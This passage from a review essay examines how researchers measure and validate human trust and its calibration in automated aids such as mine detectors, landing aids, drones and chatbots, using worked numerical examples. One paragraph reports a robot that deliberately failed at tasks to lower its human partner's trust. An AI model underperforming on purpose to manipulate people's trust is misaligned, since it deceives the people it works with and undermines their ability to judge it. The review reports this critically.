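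Workload is the least convincing of the three. Thompson's (2022) master's thesis at the same university, *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, investigated how workload depends on the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions and the pilot's other tasks. If workload rises whenever the opponent comes close, a trust estimate based on it will fall at those moments even when the pilot's trust has not changed.

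The programme also helped to fund a more recent study, *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026). Pilots did combat-related tasks during live manoeuvres while simulated autonomous agents appeared to fly the aircraft. The researchers measured gaze, head position, workload, performance and trust, with and without a system that helped pilots divide their attention between the autonomy and their other work. With the system, the pilots trusted the autonomy more, performed better and had a lower workload.

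The average rise in trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agents too little before, which the rise alone does not establish. The study also raises a problem for gaze-based estimates, because pilots' gaze partly reflects the display's guidance, and a classifier trained on pilots without that guidance may misread it.

### Accuracy and the trust label

A classifier's accuracy is how often it agrees with the labels. If the labels are ratings, a perfectly accurate classifier would reproduce the ratings, including their errors. Training on many ratings can average out random slips, such as a wrong key press, but it doesn't remove a consistent error, because a classifier that reproduces the error scores better in both training and testing.

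Suppose operators rate their trust lower when they are busy, although their attitude to the system stays the same. They report low trust in 40 of 50 busy periods and 10 of 50 quiet ones. A classifier that used only a fast heartbeat to detect when they were busy could match 80 of the 100 ratings. Researchers might then publish a trust measure with 80% accuracy that actually measures workload. Testing it on new people would not reveal the mistake if their ratings also fell when they were busy.

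It is circular to validate a trust classifier only against the kind of rating used to train it. Such a classifier may be useful because it can estimate trust more often than a pilot could answer questions, but its estimates are no more valid than the ratings it was trained on.

Other labels do not solve the problem. A classifier trained on whether the operator accepted a recommendation predicts dependence rather than trust. One trained on whether the system was working well at the time may distinguish good suggestions from poor ones by how people inspect them, even when their trust has not changed.

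### The Beta model

Another approach needs no sensors and predicts an operator's trust rating from the system performance the operator has seen. In 1992, Lee and Moray calculated trust at each moment from its previous value, the system's performance and any faults. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) bases its model on three findings from earlier research: trust depends on its previous level, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it stabilizes with experience.

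The model keeps two running totals, *a* for good experiences and *b* for bad ones. Each success adds a fixed weight *s* to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed weight *f* to *b*. The predicted trust is

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

A pilot might start with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, with each success counting 1 and each failure 4. These numbers are invented, but Guo and Yang found that failures weighed more than successes for most people.

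| Experience so far | *a* | *b* | Modelled trust | System's actual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 80% | None |
| Five successes | 13 | 2 | 87% | 5 of 5 right |
| Five successes and one failure | 13 | 6 | 13/19, or 68% | 5 of 6 right (83%) |

The name comes from the Beta distribution, a probability curve for values between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on *a* and *b*. The model uses it to predict how much ratings will vary. For Beta(13, 6), the standard deviation is about 10 percentage points, so a rating of 60% or 75% from this pilot would be unsurprising.

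If the failure had come first, modelled trust would have dropped to 8/14, or 57%, and then risen to the same 68% after the five successes. Because the final value depends only on the total numbers of successes and failures, the model cannot represent a lasting first impression, such as the one that the early recommendations seemed to leave in the F-16 experiment.

If the system's reliability *r* stays constant, modelled trust eventually approaches

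*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

For a system that is right five times in six, this pilot's trust would settle at 5/9, or about 56%. It would match the system's 83% success rate only if successes and failures had equal weight. The model therefore implies that most people will permanently rate a fairly good system below its success rate, but this is undertrust only if trust ratings and success rates are on the same scale.

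The Beta model's fixed weights are a simplification. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) asked 75 people to recognise images they had seen earlier, with advice from an automated aid, and to rate their trust after each of 40 trials. Failures changed trust more than successes, as the model assumes. But a failure lowered trust more when the person's final answer was also wrong, and a success raised it more when the person's first answer, given without the aid, was wrong. So the same error by a mine detector may reduce an analyst's trust more if it misleads the analyst than if the analyst catches it.

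### OPTIMo

Xu and Dudek's Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo) also uses the operator's actions. It treats trust as a hidden quantity and calculates how probable each level is. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) lists OPTIMo's four inputs: whether the robot succeeded, whether the operator intervened, whether the operator reported a rise or fall in trust, and occasional trust ratings between 0 and 1. Xu and Dudek fitted a separate model to each operator.

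An invented example with only two levels of trust shows how the calculation works. Suppose the model gives a 70% probability that a supervisor's trust is high. From earlier data, this supervisor intervenes in 10% of periods when trust is high and in 40% when it is low. If the supervisor now intervenes, the probability of high trust becomes

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.37.

Without an intervention, it would have risen to 78%. The real model uses much finer levels and also adjusts the probabilities after each success or failure of the robot.

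Unlike the Beta model, OPTIMo can correct its estimate when an operator reacts unusually to an error. It is still open to the same objections as all behavioural measures. A pilot who takes over to keep in practice would cause the same drop, from 70% to 37%, as one who had lost confidence. Researchers have built a similar network from data on simulated ship navigation, and *TIP* (2023) extends trust inference to teams with several people and several robots.

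Some robots already use such estimates to choose their actions. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a robot that cleared a table with a human partner, in tests with 201 people in simulation and 20 with a real robot. It moved low-risk objects first to build trust, and sometimes failed on purpose when its model predicted that less trust would improve the team's results. A robot that acts on a wrong estimate can damage appropriate trust.

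### How well the models predict ratings

Guo and Yang compared three models using data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones and searched the drones' images for threats. A simulated detector gave alerts and was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Each person rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

For each participant in turn, the researchers used data from the other 38 to find typical starting totals and weights. They then adjusted these to fit the participant's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, and predicted the rest. The Beta model's root-mean-square error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for OPTIMo.

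The comparison put OPTIMo at a disadvantage because the researchers removed operators' interventions from its inputs so that all three models used only the detector's performance. The comparison also left out the simplest forecast, which repeats the last rating until a new one arrives. Most people's trust changed little after the early trials, so this forecast might have done nearly as well.

The Beta model still needs ratings from the operator. Its error was 0.059 with a rating after every second trial and 0.085 with one after every 25 trials. Lengthening the initial training from 5 to 40 ratings reduced the error only from 0.076 to 0.068. A few early ratings and an occasional later one therefore seem to be enough in a task like this, and they burden the operator much less than constant questions.

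Guo and Yang sorted participants into those whose ratings followed the model, "oscillators" whose ratings fluctuated widely, and "disbelievers" whose trust stayed low throughout. Four participants reported very low trust almost all the time. Guo and Yang used the size of the prediction error to form these groups, so "oscillator" partly means a person whose ratings the model failed to predict. A supervisor would probably most want to track the trust of operators like that.

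The model also assumes that each output is either right or wrong and that the operator knows the result at once. This is rarely true of missed mines or small position errors. Given the system's true error record, the model would predict a loss of trust over errors the operator had not noticed. It requires a record of errors as the operator perceived them, which is much harder to collect.

Learned components can also break the assumption that reliability is constant. Suppose the pilot in the example has seen 500 successes and 100 failures, so modelled trust is 56%. The developer then installs a retrained network, which fails ten times in a row. Modelled trust falls only to 53% because the totals are already so large, whereas a real pilot would probably have switched the system off.

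## Scores that compare trust with reliability

To find out whether an operator trusts a system too much or too little, researchers have to compare the trust estimate with the system's reliability. The simplest way is to put both on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtract reliability from trust. A positive difference means overtrust and a negative one undertrust, with a small tolerance around zero to allow for noise.

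### A running gap

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, describe a test system that calculates this difference while people work. They tested it with a chatbot built on a large language model, not with a sensing or navigation aid. Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, which produced 144 recorded steps. At each step, the software calculated

gap = estimated trust − estimated trustworthiness.

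It classed participants as well calibrated if the gap was at most 0.06 in the legal tasks, 0.07 in the financial tasks and 0.08 in the hiring tasks. It displayed a warning when the gap was larger.

Both estimates are indirect. About 85% of the weight in the trust estimate comes from whether the participant accepted the chatbot's answer, so this estimate mostly reflects dependence. The trustworthiness estimate starts at 0.925, the language model's score on a broad multiple-choice test. It then changes only when a hidden experimenter, who adds flaws and corrections to the chatbot's work, enters the severity of each one.

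In one session, a participant without legal training began with a trust estimate of 0.66. The gap between this and the chatbot's estimated reliability was −0.27, so the software classed the participant as undertrusting before the chatbot had answered anything. All 15 sessions began with undertrust for the same reason. Later, an added flaw lowered the chatbot's estimated reliability to 0.49 while estimated trust was still 0.88, a gap of +0.38. But the software lowers the reliability estimate before the participant sees the flawed answer. One step later, after the participant had rated that answer, the gap fell to +0.16.

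The gap can also shrink without any loss of trust. Corrections narrowed it in all six cases where participants were overtrusting, because each correction raised the chatbot's estimate, but estimated trust rose in three of those cases. Ding and colleagues now doubt that the difference between two single numbers is a suitable criterion, and propose using the underlying evidence instead.

### Which reliability?

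Even with perfect estimates, the score depends on which measure of reliability the researcher chooses. For example, the mine detector described earlier searched 1,000 images and gave 116 alerts, 18 of them correct. An analyst might rate their trust in it at 75 out of 100.

| Measure of reliability | Value | Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all images | 90% | −15 | Undertrust |
| Alerts that are right | 16% | +59 | Overtrust |
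| Silences that are right | 99.8% | −25 | Undertrust |

An analyst deciding whether to act on an alert needs the second figure, and one deciding whether to skip an unmarked image needs the third. No single rating can match both, so the researcher has to ask about alerts and unmarked images separately.

Whether calibration has improved can also depend on the measure used. With the higher threshold described earlier, accuracy rises to 97.4% and 41% of alerts are correct. If the analyst's rating stays at 75, the gap for accuracy widens from −15 to −22, while the gap for alerts narrows from +59 to +34.

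Scores also differ in whether they compare trust with the system's long-run record or only with the part of it that the operator has seen. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, had 418 people in the UK judge the output of a learned skin-lesion classifier on 15 images each. They compared these judgements with the classifier's overall accuracy, and with its accuracy, precision and recall on the images each person had seen. Someone who sees an unlucky run of errors and lowers their trust accordingly is well calibrated to what they have seen, but trusts the system less than its long-run record warrants.

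### Does a rating share a scale with a probability?

Subtracting 90% from a trust rating of 75 assumes that 90 would be the appropriate rating for a system that is right 90% of the time. The usual questionnaires don't establish this. A rating of 75 may mean "fairly high" to one analyst and "barely acceptable" to another.

Converting the rating adds another arbitrary choice. For some of its ratings, CRiDiT converts a seven-point answer *x* to (*x* − 1)/6, so a 4 becomes 0.50, whereas dividing by seven would give 0.57. That difference of 0.07 is larger than the tolerance for the legal tasks, so the choice of formula alone could change a result from good calibration to overtrust.

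Some researchers set the thresholds for overtrust and undertrust using people's own descriptions of their trust. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) surveyed 938 people who had watched videos about police facial recognition or biometric payment. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire and chose a phrase such as "I mostly trust it", which the researchers used to divide the questionnaire scores into ranges. They treat the highest range as possible overtrust and the lowest as undertrust. The ranges make scores easier to read but don't account for how often either system is wrong, so a person who fully trusted an almost perfect system would still appear to overtrust it. Beltrão and colleagues advise interpreting the scores in context.

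Another approach is to ask operators for a number with a definite meaning, such as how many of the next 100 alerts will be right. An answer of 75 can then be compared directly with the true figure of 16. However, the question measures a belief about reliability, which is only one source of trust. In practice the two may be hard to tell apart. Ventura and colleagues asked for trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy on every image, and their participants barely distinguished between them. People may base their trust on expected accuracy, or they may just give similar answers to similar questions asked together.

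Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, plan to measure dependence as a percentage, like reliability. In their game, a simulated robot can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of the shapes on a conveyor belt in time, and the player decides how much of the work to give it. The best share to give the robot need not equal its reliability, because it also depends on how many shapes the player could sort alone, which the researchers set at about 80%.

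### Resolution and specificity

Researchers can avoid part of the scale problem by measuring whether trust changes when reliability does. Lee and See call this relationship "resolution". Resolution is poor when large differences in a system's capability produce only small differences in trust.

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) surveyed 96 papers in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* and found that the most common way to assess calibration was to compare trust in a more reliable system with trust in a less reliable one. They point out that this measure is only relative, because people can trust the better system more and still overtrust both. Other studies correlate trust with reliability, or calculate the slope, which is how many points trust rises for each percentage point of reliability. The table shows invented ratings from four operators who used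 aids that were 60%, 75% and 90% reliable.

| Operator | Trust at 60% | Trust at 75% | Trust at 90% | Average gap | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 75 | 90 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| B | 74 | 75 | 76 | 0 | 0.07 | 1 |
| C | 30 | 45 | 60 | −30 | 1.0 | 1 |
| D | 50 | 75 | 100 | 0 | 1.7 | 1 |

The correlation is perfect for all four operators, although B hardly reacts to reliability. B's average gap is zero because B overtrusts the worst aid by 14 points and undertrusts the best one by the same amount. The slope reveals B's problem, but it doesn't show that C's trust is always 30 points too low. Operator D overreacts. *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?* (Merritt, Lee and colleagues, 2015) used a score like the slope, called trust sensitivity, and warned that people with very high scores may be overreacting. A study therefore needs to report the gap at each level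 of reliability as well as the slope.

Specificity describes whether trust differs between parts of a system or between situations. In Lee and See's terms, high functional specificity means that trust in each function reflects what that function can do. High temporal specificity means that trust follows moment-to-moment changes in reliability, including those caused by changing conditions.

Suppose a pilot gave the runway network that Dario and colleagues tested a trust rating of 70 in all conditions. If the scales were comparable, the network's error rates would put the gap between trust and reliability at −10 on ordinary images, −1 in heavy fog and +52 with heavy image noise. A researcher who asked for one overall rating after mostly clear flights would find nothing wrong. To score specificity, the researcher can divide the difference in trust between two conditions by the difference in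 reliability, which gives zero for this pilot because the trust rating never changes.

Low temporal specificity is not always the operator's fault, since a pilot often has no sign that a position error is growing.

### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

An operator can have a sensible level of overall trust in a system but still believe it at the wrong moments. To detect this, researchers count how often the operator accepts correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice. The total number of acceptances is not enough, because it combines correct and incorrect advice.

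| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts accepted | 17 of 18 (94%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| False alerts accepted | 49 of 98 (50%) | 56 of 98 (57%) |
| All alerts accepted | 66 of 116 (57%) | 66 of 116 (57%) |
| Accepted alerts that were right | 26% | 15% |

Both analysts comply with 57% of the alerts, so a score based on total compliance would rate them as equally well calibrated. But the second analyst rejects eight of the 18 mines and would have done about as well by accepting 66 alerts at random.

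Signal detection theory summarises the difference in one number, the sensitivity *d′*. If *H* is the share of true alerts accepted and *F* the share of false alerts accepted, then

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*).

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the first analyst, *d′* is 1.59 − 0, or 1.59. For the second, it is 0.14 − 0.18, or −0.04, which means the analyst can't tell good alerts from bad ones.

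A second number, the criterion *c*, describes the general tendency to accept or reject:

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)].

Negative values mean a tendency to accept. The first analyst's criterion is −0.80 and the second's is −0.16, even though they accept the same number of alerts. The formula gives *H* and *F* equal weight, whereas the 98 false alerts dominate the total accepted.

These figures need a fair amount of data. If the first analyst had accepted all 18 true alerts, z(*H*) would be infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the same formulas to tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, recommends avoiding this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. This would reduce the first analyst's *d′* from 1.59 to 1.41. With only 18 true alerts, the estimate is also very uncertain, and a 95% interval around 1.59 runs from roughly 0.6 to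 2.6.

The same analysis works for switching, where people answer before they see the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with ten datasets in which people received AI advice on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. When the advice contradicted their own answer, people on average adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. These averages correspond to a *d′* of about 0.4 and a criterion of about +0.6, so people were reluctant to change their answers and only slightly better than chance at knowing when they should.

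A component can make this easier by showing a confidence score with each output. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a signal-detection model to show that a less accurate AI can lead to better human decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence scores better separate its right answers from its wrong ones. For the second analyst, an informative confidence score on each alert might help more than a slightly better detector.

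### Should dependence equal reliability?

Some studies define an ideal amount of dependence and count any deviation as overtrust or undertrust. In one experiment that Wischnewski and colleagues describe, people looked for dangerous vehicles in images and could hand images over to an aid. At a given reliability, handing over 18 images counted as overtrust and 10 as undertrust. But the ideal is hard to define because it depends on how serious the consequences of errors are.

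The table gives each policy's total penalty over the 116 alerts, with a penalty of 1 for following up a false alert and 2, 10 or 100 for rejecting a real mine.

| Policy | Mine costs 2 | Mine costs 10 | Mine costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every alert | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Reject every alert | 36 | 180 | 1,800 |
| Accept 16% of alerts at random | 46 | 167 | 1,536 |
| First analyst | 51 | 59 | 149 |
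| Second analyst | 72 | 136 | 856 |

Accepting 16% of the alerts because 16% are correct is never the best policy. If missing a mine is 100 times as bad as accepting a false alert, the analyst should accept every alert, even though 84% are false. Even the first analyst, who is good at telling correct alerts from false ones, would do worse by rejecting any. If missing a mine is only twice as bad, rejecting every alert does the least harm. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* accounts for the relative harm of these errors by defining overreliance as using a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes.

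The operator's own skill matters just as much as the aid's reliability. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the person and the aid separate sensitivities, since either may be the better detector. For example, an aid might be right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, with errors unrelated to the operator's. If the operator alone is right 95% of the time, the aid is right in only 32% of their disagreements, and the operator should keep their own answer unless something else favours the aid. If the operator is right 70% of the time, the aid is right in 79% of disagreements, and the operator should normally accept the aid's answer.

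In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) score how well a person relies on an AI. They consider only cases where the two disagree, and compare the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always picks the answer with the better expected payoff. They divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

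In an invented example, an analyst and a detector disagree about 100 images. The detector is right on 45 of the 50 clear images and 15 of the 50 cluttered ones. The ideal decision-maker follows the detector on the clear images and the analyst on the cluttered ones, which gives 45 + 35 = 80 right answers. Always following the detector would give 60, so good judgement can add at most 20. If the real analyst follows the detector 60 times and gets 62 right answers, the best possible result with that many acceptances is 76. Of the 20 available answers, the analyst has lost 4 by accepting too often (a reliance loss of 20%) and 14 by accepting in the wrong cases (a discrimination loss of 70%).

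Dividing the loss in this way can change the explanation for it. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers had suspected overreliance. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this caused very little of the loss. Nearly all of it came from poor discrimination, so telling people to trust the AI less would hardly have helped. The size of the discrimination loss is uncertain, because a benchmark fitted to the experiment's own data can overstate how well the ideal decision-maker would perform. However, Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious benchmark.

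### Is calibration the right goal?

Many researchers still treat calibration as essential. Ventura and colleagues regard it as a safety requirement in high-stakes uses, and Beltrão and colleagues argue for calibrating people's trust in technology instead of maximizing it. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) calls calibration necessary for the most appropriate decision. It proposes an algorithm that learns from past results when to follow the AI, and judges calibration by how much decisions improve. The paper says the method does not try to uncover what people feel or believe. The method may well produce better decisions, but it measures how well the operator depends on the AI and does not establish whether the operator's trust is appropriate.

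The claim of necessity also seems too strong. In the cost example, an analyst who believed 90% of the alerts were right would accept them all, which is the best policy when a missed mine has a cost of 100. This analyst badly overtrusts the detector but still makes the right decisions. The error would matter if a missed mine had a lower cost or if the analyst had time to follow up only 20 alerts.

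Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to calibration as a general goal. They argue that it requires a known correct answer, a stable standard for judging the system, and a decision whose aims and options are already settled. Their example is a hiker who asks an AI tool which path to take in fog as a storm approaches. The tool correctly recommends the shorter path. The hiker takes it and slips on wet ground where no trees give shelter from the rain. The hiker's trust in the recommendation was justified, but perhaps the better decision was to wait or turn back. Benk and Sokol accept that both calibration and the framework by Guo and colleagues, which assumes known payoffs, are useful for well-defined problems.

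How far the objection applies depends on the operator's job. An object on the seabed either is or isn't a mine, even if the analyst never finds out which, and an aircraft has a definite position. A suggested course for a ship is more like the hiker's path. Several courses may avoid a collision, and the officer of the watch has to weigh distance from other ships against delay and the risk of confusing their crews. A researcher can count how often the suggested course would keep a safe distance, but that measures only part of what makes the suggestion good. The requirement for a stable standard is also a problem for any learned component that the developer retrains.

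Berger and colleagues propose an arrangement that depends less on calibrated trust. One person and the AI each answer without seeing the other's answer, and if they disagree, a second person independently decides. In a simulation using people's existing unaided answers, this was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice directly. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, whereas advised people changed their answer in 34% of cases. But the second person rejected wrong AI answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for advised people. The arrangement also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. A navy could probably provide one for reviewing sonar images after a survey, but doing so would be much harder on a ship's bridge with another vessel approaching.

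## Why trust measures are hard to validate

A trust measure is valid if it captures trust and not something else. Engineers can check a protection level against a more accurate instrument that records the aircraft's true position. No instrument records a pilot's true trust, so researchers have no equivalent reference for checking a questionnaire, a log of overrides or a gaze classifier. Psychologists call this the criterion problem.

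Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. A good trust measure should agree with other measures of trust without simply reflecting workload or how much operators like the system. It should also predict what operators do later, and change when the system's reliability changes. The table shows why none of these tests is decisive.

| Test | Why a good result can mislead | Why a poor result can mislead |
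|---|---|---|
| Agreement with another trust measure | Both may share an error, such as a person's habit of giving high ratings | The other measure may be the bad one |
| Separation from workload and liking | The measure may reflect something else that nobody recorded | A good aid may reduce workload and earn both liking and trust |
| Prediction of later behaviour | A better aid may raise ratings and use separately | Behaviour has many causes besides trust |
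| Response to a known change in reliability | The measure may capture only perceived accuracy | Operators may not have noticed the change |

In the Army aviator study by Ranes and colleagues, trust ratings did not predict use of the automation, but they were higher among aviators who had scored higher beforehand on a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation. These results could mean that the ratings mainly measured a general attitude to machines, or that the ratings were valid but workload and the type of task determined use.

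Ranes and colleagues recommend developing trust measures that capture behaviour rather than belief, but these would measure dependence.

Testing a measure against reliability is also slightly circular, because it assumes that trust follows reliability, which is what researchers want to find out. They can partly avoid this by starting with extreme cases, such as a chatbot that insists the sky is brown, where almost anyone would expect trust to differ. A measure that detects these differences has some use, but it may still miss the smaller changes that matter in operation.

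### An attempt to change trust on purpose

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory wanted a reliable way to raise or lower drone operators' trust, so that later experiments could test how fatigue affects it. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, by Wilson, Long and colleagues, describes a trial in which 22 qualified operators of the Army's Gray Eagle and Shadow drones each carried out one 60-minute mission in the Army's simulator. Their main task was to search a busy civilian area for a high-value target. A simulated aid also reported the locations of enemy armoured vehicles, and operators had to confirm or deny each report before it disappeared from the screen. The aid was 90% accurate, with 10% false positives, for 11 operators, and 70% accurate, with 30% false positives, for the other 11.

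Trust scores after the mission did not differ significantly between the groups, either on the scale of Jian and colleagues or on a second questionnaire. The p-values were .77 and .82, so differences this large would be very common even if accuracy had no effect on trust. The groups were less than 0.2 standard deviations apart, whereas earlier experiments had led Wilson and colleagues to expect a full standard deviation. (They print a test statistic of 3.0 for the first scale, which would mean a clear difference. A value of 0.30 would fit the p-value, so this is probably a misprint.)

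The small sample alone could explain this result. The researchers had planned for 34 operators, which would have given them about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation. The pandemic cut recruitment short at 22, which left about a 61% chance of detecting that difference and about a 20% chance of detecting one half as large. The scores are still compatible with a true difference of 0.7 standard deviations, so the study does not show that accuracy had no effect.

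The manipulation may also have been too weak. If the aid had given ten alerts in the hour, one group would have seen about one false alert and the other about three. Operators had to check every alert anyway, so a false one was little extra burden, and the aid was not part of their main task. Ranes and colleagues compared the same two levels of reliability and suggest that their aviators regarded both as good enough. However, *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) cites research that puts the minimum performance for initial trust between 70% and 85%, depending on the task. By that standard, operators should have had trouble trusting the less reliable aid at all.

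Answers to two statements suggest that the operators did notice the difference in accuracy. Those with the more accurate aid agreed more strongly that it "analyzes problems consistently" and that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. If those with the less accurate aid noticed its errors and trusted it less, the full questionnaires did not detect the difference in trust. But this evidence is weak, because Wilson and colleagues do not explain why they singled out these two statements, and about one in 20 comparisons should be significant by chance alone.

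The paper also reports that accuracy affected trust most among the most tired operators. This analysis split 22 people into six groups, an average of fewer than four per group, and used fatigue ratings taken after the mission, which the aid itself might have influenced. Nobody was well rested, since most operators arrived at about six in the evening after more than 12 hours on duty. The discussion treats the fatigue result as support for the idea that accuracy drives trust, but the abstract's conclusion that the manipulation was not effective without modification is safer.

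So we cannot tell from the experiment whether the questionnaires failed. A better test would have each operator use the aid at several levels of reliability, including a very poor one, and record which errors the operator noticed. If operators noticed the errors and stopped acting on alerts but gave the same trust scores as before, the questionnaire would probably be at fault. Wilson and colleagues recorded how operators used the aid, but their results do not compare use between the groups.

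### How much measurement noise can explain

Noisy measures might also explain why trust ratings and dependence are so weakly related. If a pilot presses the wrong number on a rating scale, or overrides a landing aid because of a passing distraction, the error weakens any correlation between the two measures. Psychologists call the share of variation that does not come from random error a measure's reliability. The word "consistency" avoids confusion with the reliability of the system. The standard correction is

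corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(consistency of first measure × consistency of second measure).

Suppose a trust questionnaire has a consistency of .9 and a behavioural measure has a consistency of .6. Correcting for random error then raises the average correlation between trust and dependence from .15 to .15/√.54, or about .20. Trust would account for about 4% of the variation in dependence instead of 2%, so random error of this size does not explain why the correlation is weak.

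Only very poor measures would make a strong relationship look weak. For a true correlation of .5 to appear as .15, the consistencies of the two measures would have to multiply to .09. If the questionnaire had a consistency of .9, the behavioural measure's would have to be .1, so 90% of its variation would be noise. A single decision to switch an aid on might be nearly that noisy, but a count over hundreds of alerts probably would not be.

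The correction removes only random error, so it does not help if a questionnaire consistently measures the wrong thing. Cronbach's alpha, the usual estimate of consistency, reflects only how well the items agree at one sitting. It does not measure how much an operator's answers vary from day to day, so it can make a questionnaire look more consistent over time than it is.

### Failures that most operators never see

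Testing a trust measure against a change in reliability is much harder when failures are rare. If a system fails with probability *p* at each use, independently of earlier uses, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table compares two landing aids, one of which fails ten times as often as the other.

| | Fails once in 1,000 uses | Fails once in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
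| Pilots who see no failure in 500 uses | 61% | 95% |
| Pilots who see at least one | 39% | 5% |
| Failure-free uses needed to rule out this failure rate with 95% confidence | about 3,000 | about 30,000 |
| Average number of failures among 20 pilots with 500 uses each | 10 | 1 |

Most pilots see no failures, whether they use the better or the worse aid. A pilot who first thought the two equally likely, and then saw no failure in 500 landings, should put the chance of having the better aid at only 61%. At two landings a day, it would take more than four years without a failure to rule out the worse aid's failure rate. Both figures assume that pilots notice every failure.

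A validation study would have the same problem. Suppose trust drops by 20 points on a 100-point scale in every pilot who sees a failure, and ratings otherwise have a standard deviation of 20. After 500 uses, average trust in the two aids would differ by only about 7 points. Researchers would need roughly 150 pilots in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even if the measure worked perfectly.

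Experimenters usually avoid the problem by making an aid wrong 10% to 40% of the time. This makes studies feasible but validates a measure only for frequent, visible errors. When failures are rare, an operator's trust has to come mostly from training, test results and what colleagues report. In informal interviews for *Technology Trust* (Anderson and Mun, 2019), a small group of serving and former military personnel said that a technology's reputation within the team mattered as much as personal experience. This is reasonable, because 20 pilots who pooled their records could probably tell the two landing aids apart, whereas one pilot usually could not.

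Testers can be misled in the same way as operators. Razin and Alexander describe the US Patriot missile-defence system, which used conventional automation. In Iraq in 2003, it intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Before the war, the Army had tested it with a few live intercepts, tens of passes by real aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. During the war, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that the tests had lacked. Even without those differences, a system that misidentified one friendly aircraft in 10,000 would have a 95% chance of making no errors in 500 test passes.

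### Validating measures with real crews

Researchers who study real crews and equipment instead of students and simulations lose much of their experimental control. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe an Army effort to develop a trust questionnaire for weapons with AI. They collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, from a tabletop exercise to live firing. They considered existing questionnaires too general, so they asked, among other things, how soldiers would compare the AI with a human "battle buddy" in situations where people could die.

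The first version of the questionnaire did not work well. A factor analysis of answers from 67 soldiers at three events produced four factors. The first concerned whether the device followed the mission plan, the second its dangers, and the third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because favourable statements about trust counted negatively towards it. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire might not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. It is hard to tell whether the fourth factor came from the questions or from chance, because there were so few soldiers and they had used different weapons.

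Few experts are available for trust studies, which limits every kind of validation. Detecting a correlation of .15 with 80% probability takes about 350 people, twenty times the number of aviators in the study by Ranes and colleagues. Researchers could recruit that many people online, but a measure that works for online participants may not work for pilots.

Equipment failures can also disrupt a validation study. At one live event, Mezzacappa and colleagues assigned soldiers to groups in which a drone would perform with varying success. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The breakdowns gave the soldiers reason to change their trust, but they were not the controlled change in reliability that validation requires.

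Measuring trust can change what operators do. In the Army exercises, soldiers wore cameras and audio recorders, and one platoon answered trust questions before training, after training and after two sets of missions. Operators who know that researchers are watching may check a system more carefully. Razin and Alexander warn that too many questions tire people and lower the quality of their answers. Researchers could test the effect of the questions by asking a randomly chosen half of the operators only at the end, then comparing both groups' final ratings and use of the system. This takes more operators, and such studies already have too few.

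Learned components add another difficulty because they may change before a study is finished. Wilson and colleagues' project, including the pandemic delay, ran from October 2018 to July 2021, and a developer could retrain a target detector many times in that period. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that rapid changes make it hard to generalise from particular tests. If trust scores rise after an update, the new version may be better, the operators may have gained experience, or news of the update may have reassured them. Separating these causes would require some operators to keep using the old version, which a navy might reasonably refuse if the update fixed a dangerous fault.

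### What the aeromedical review recommends

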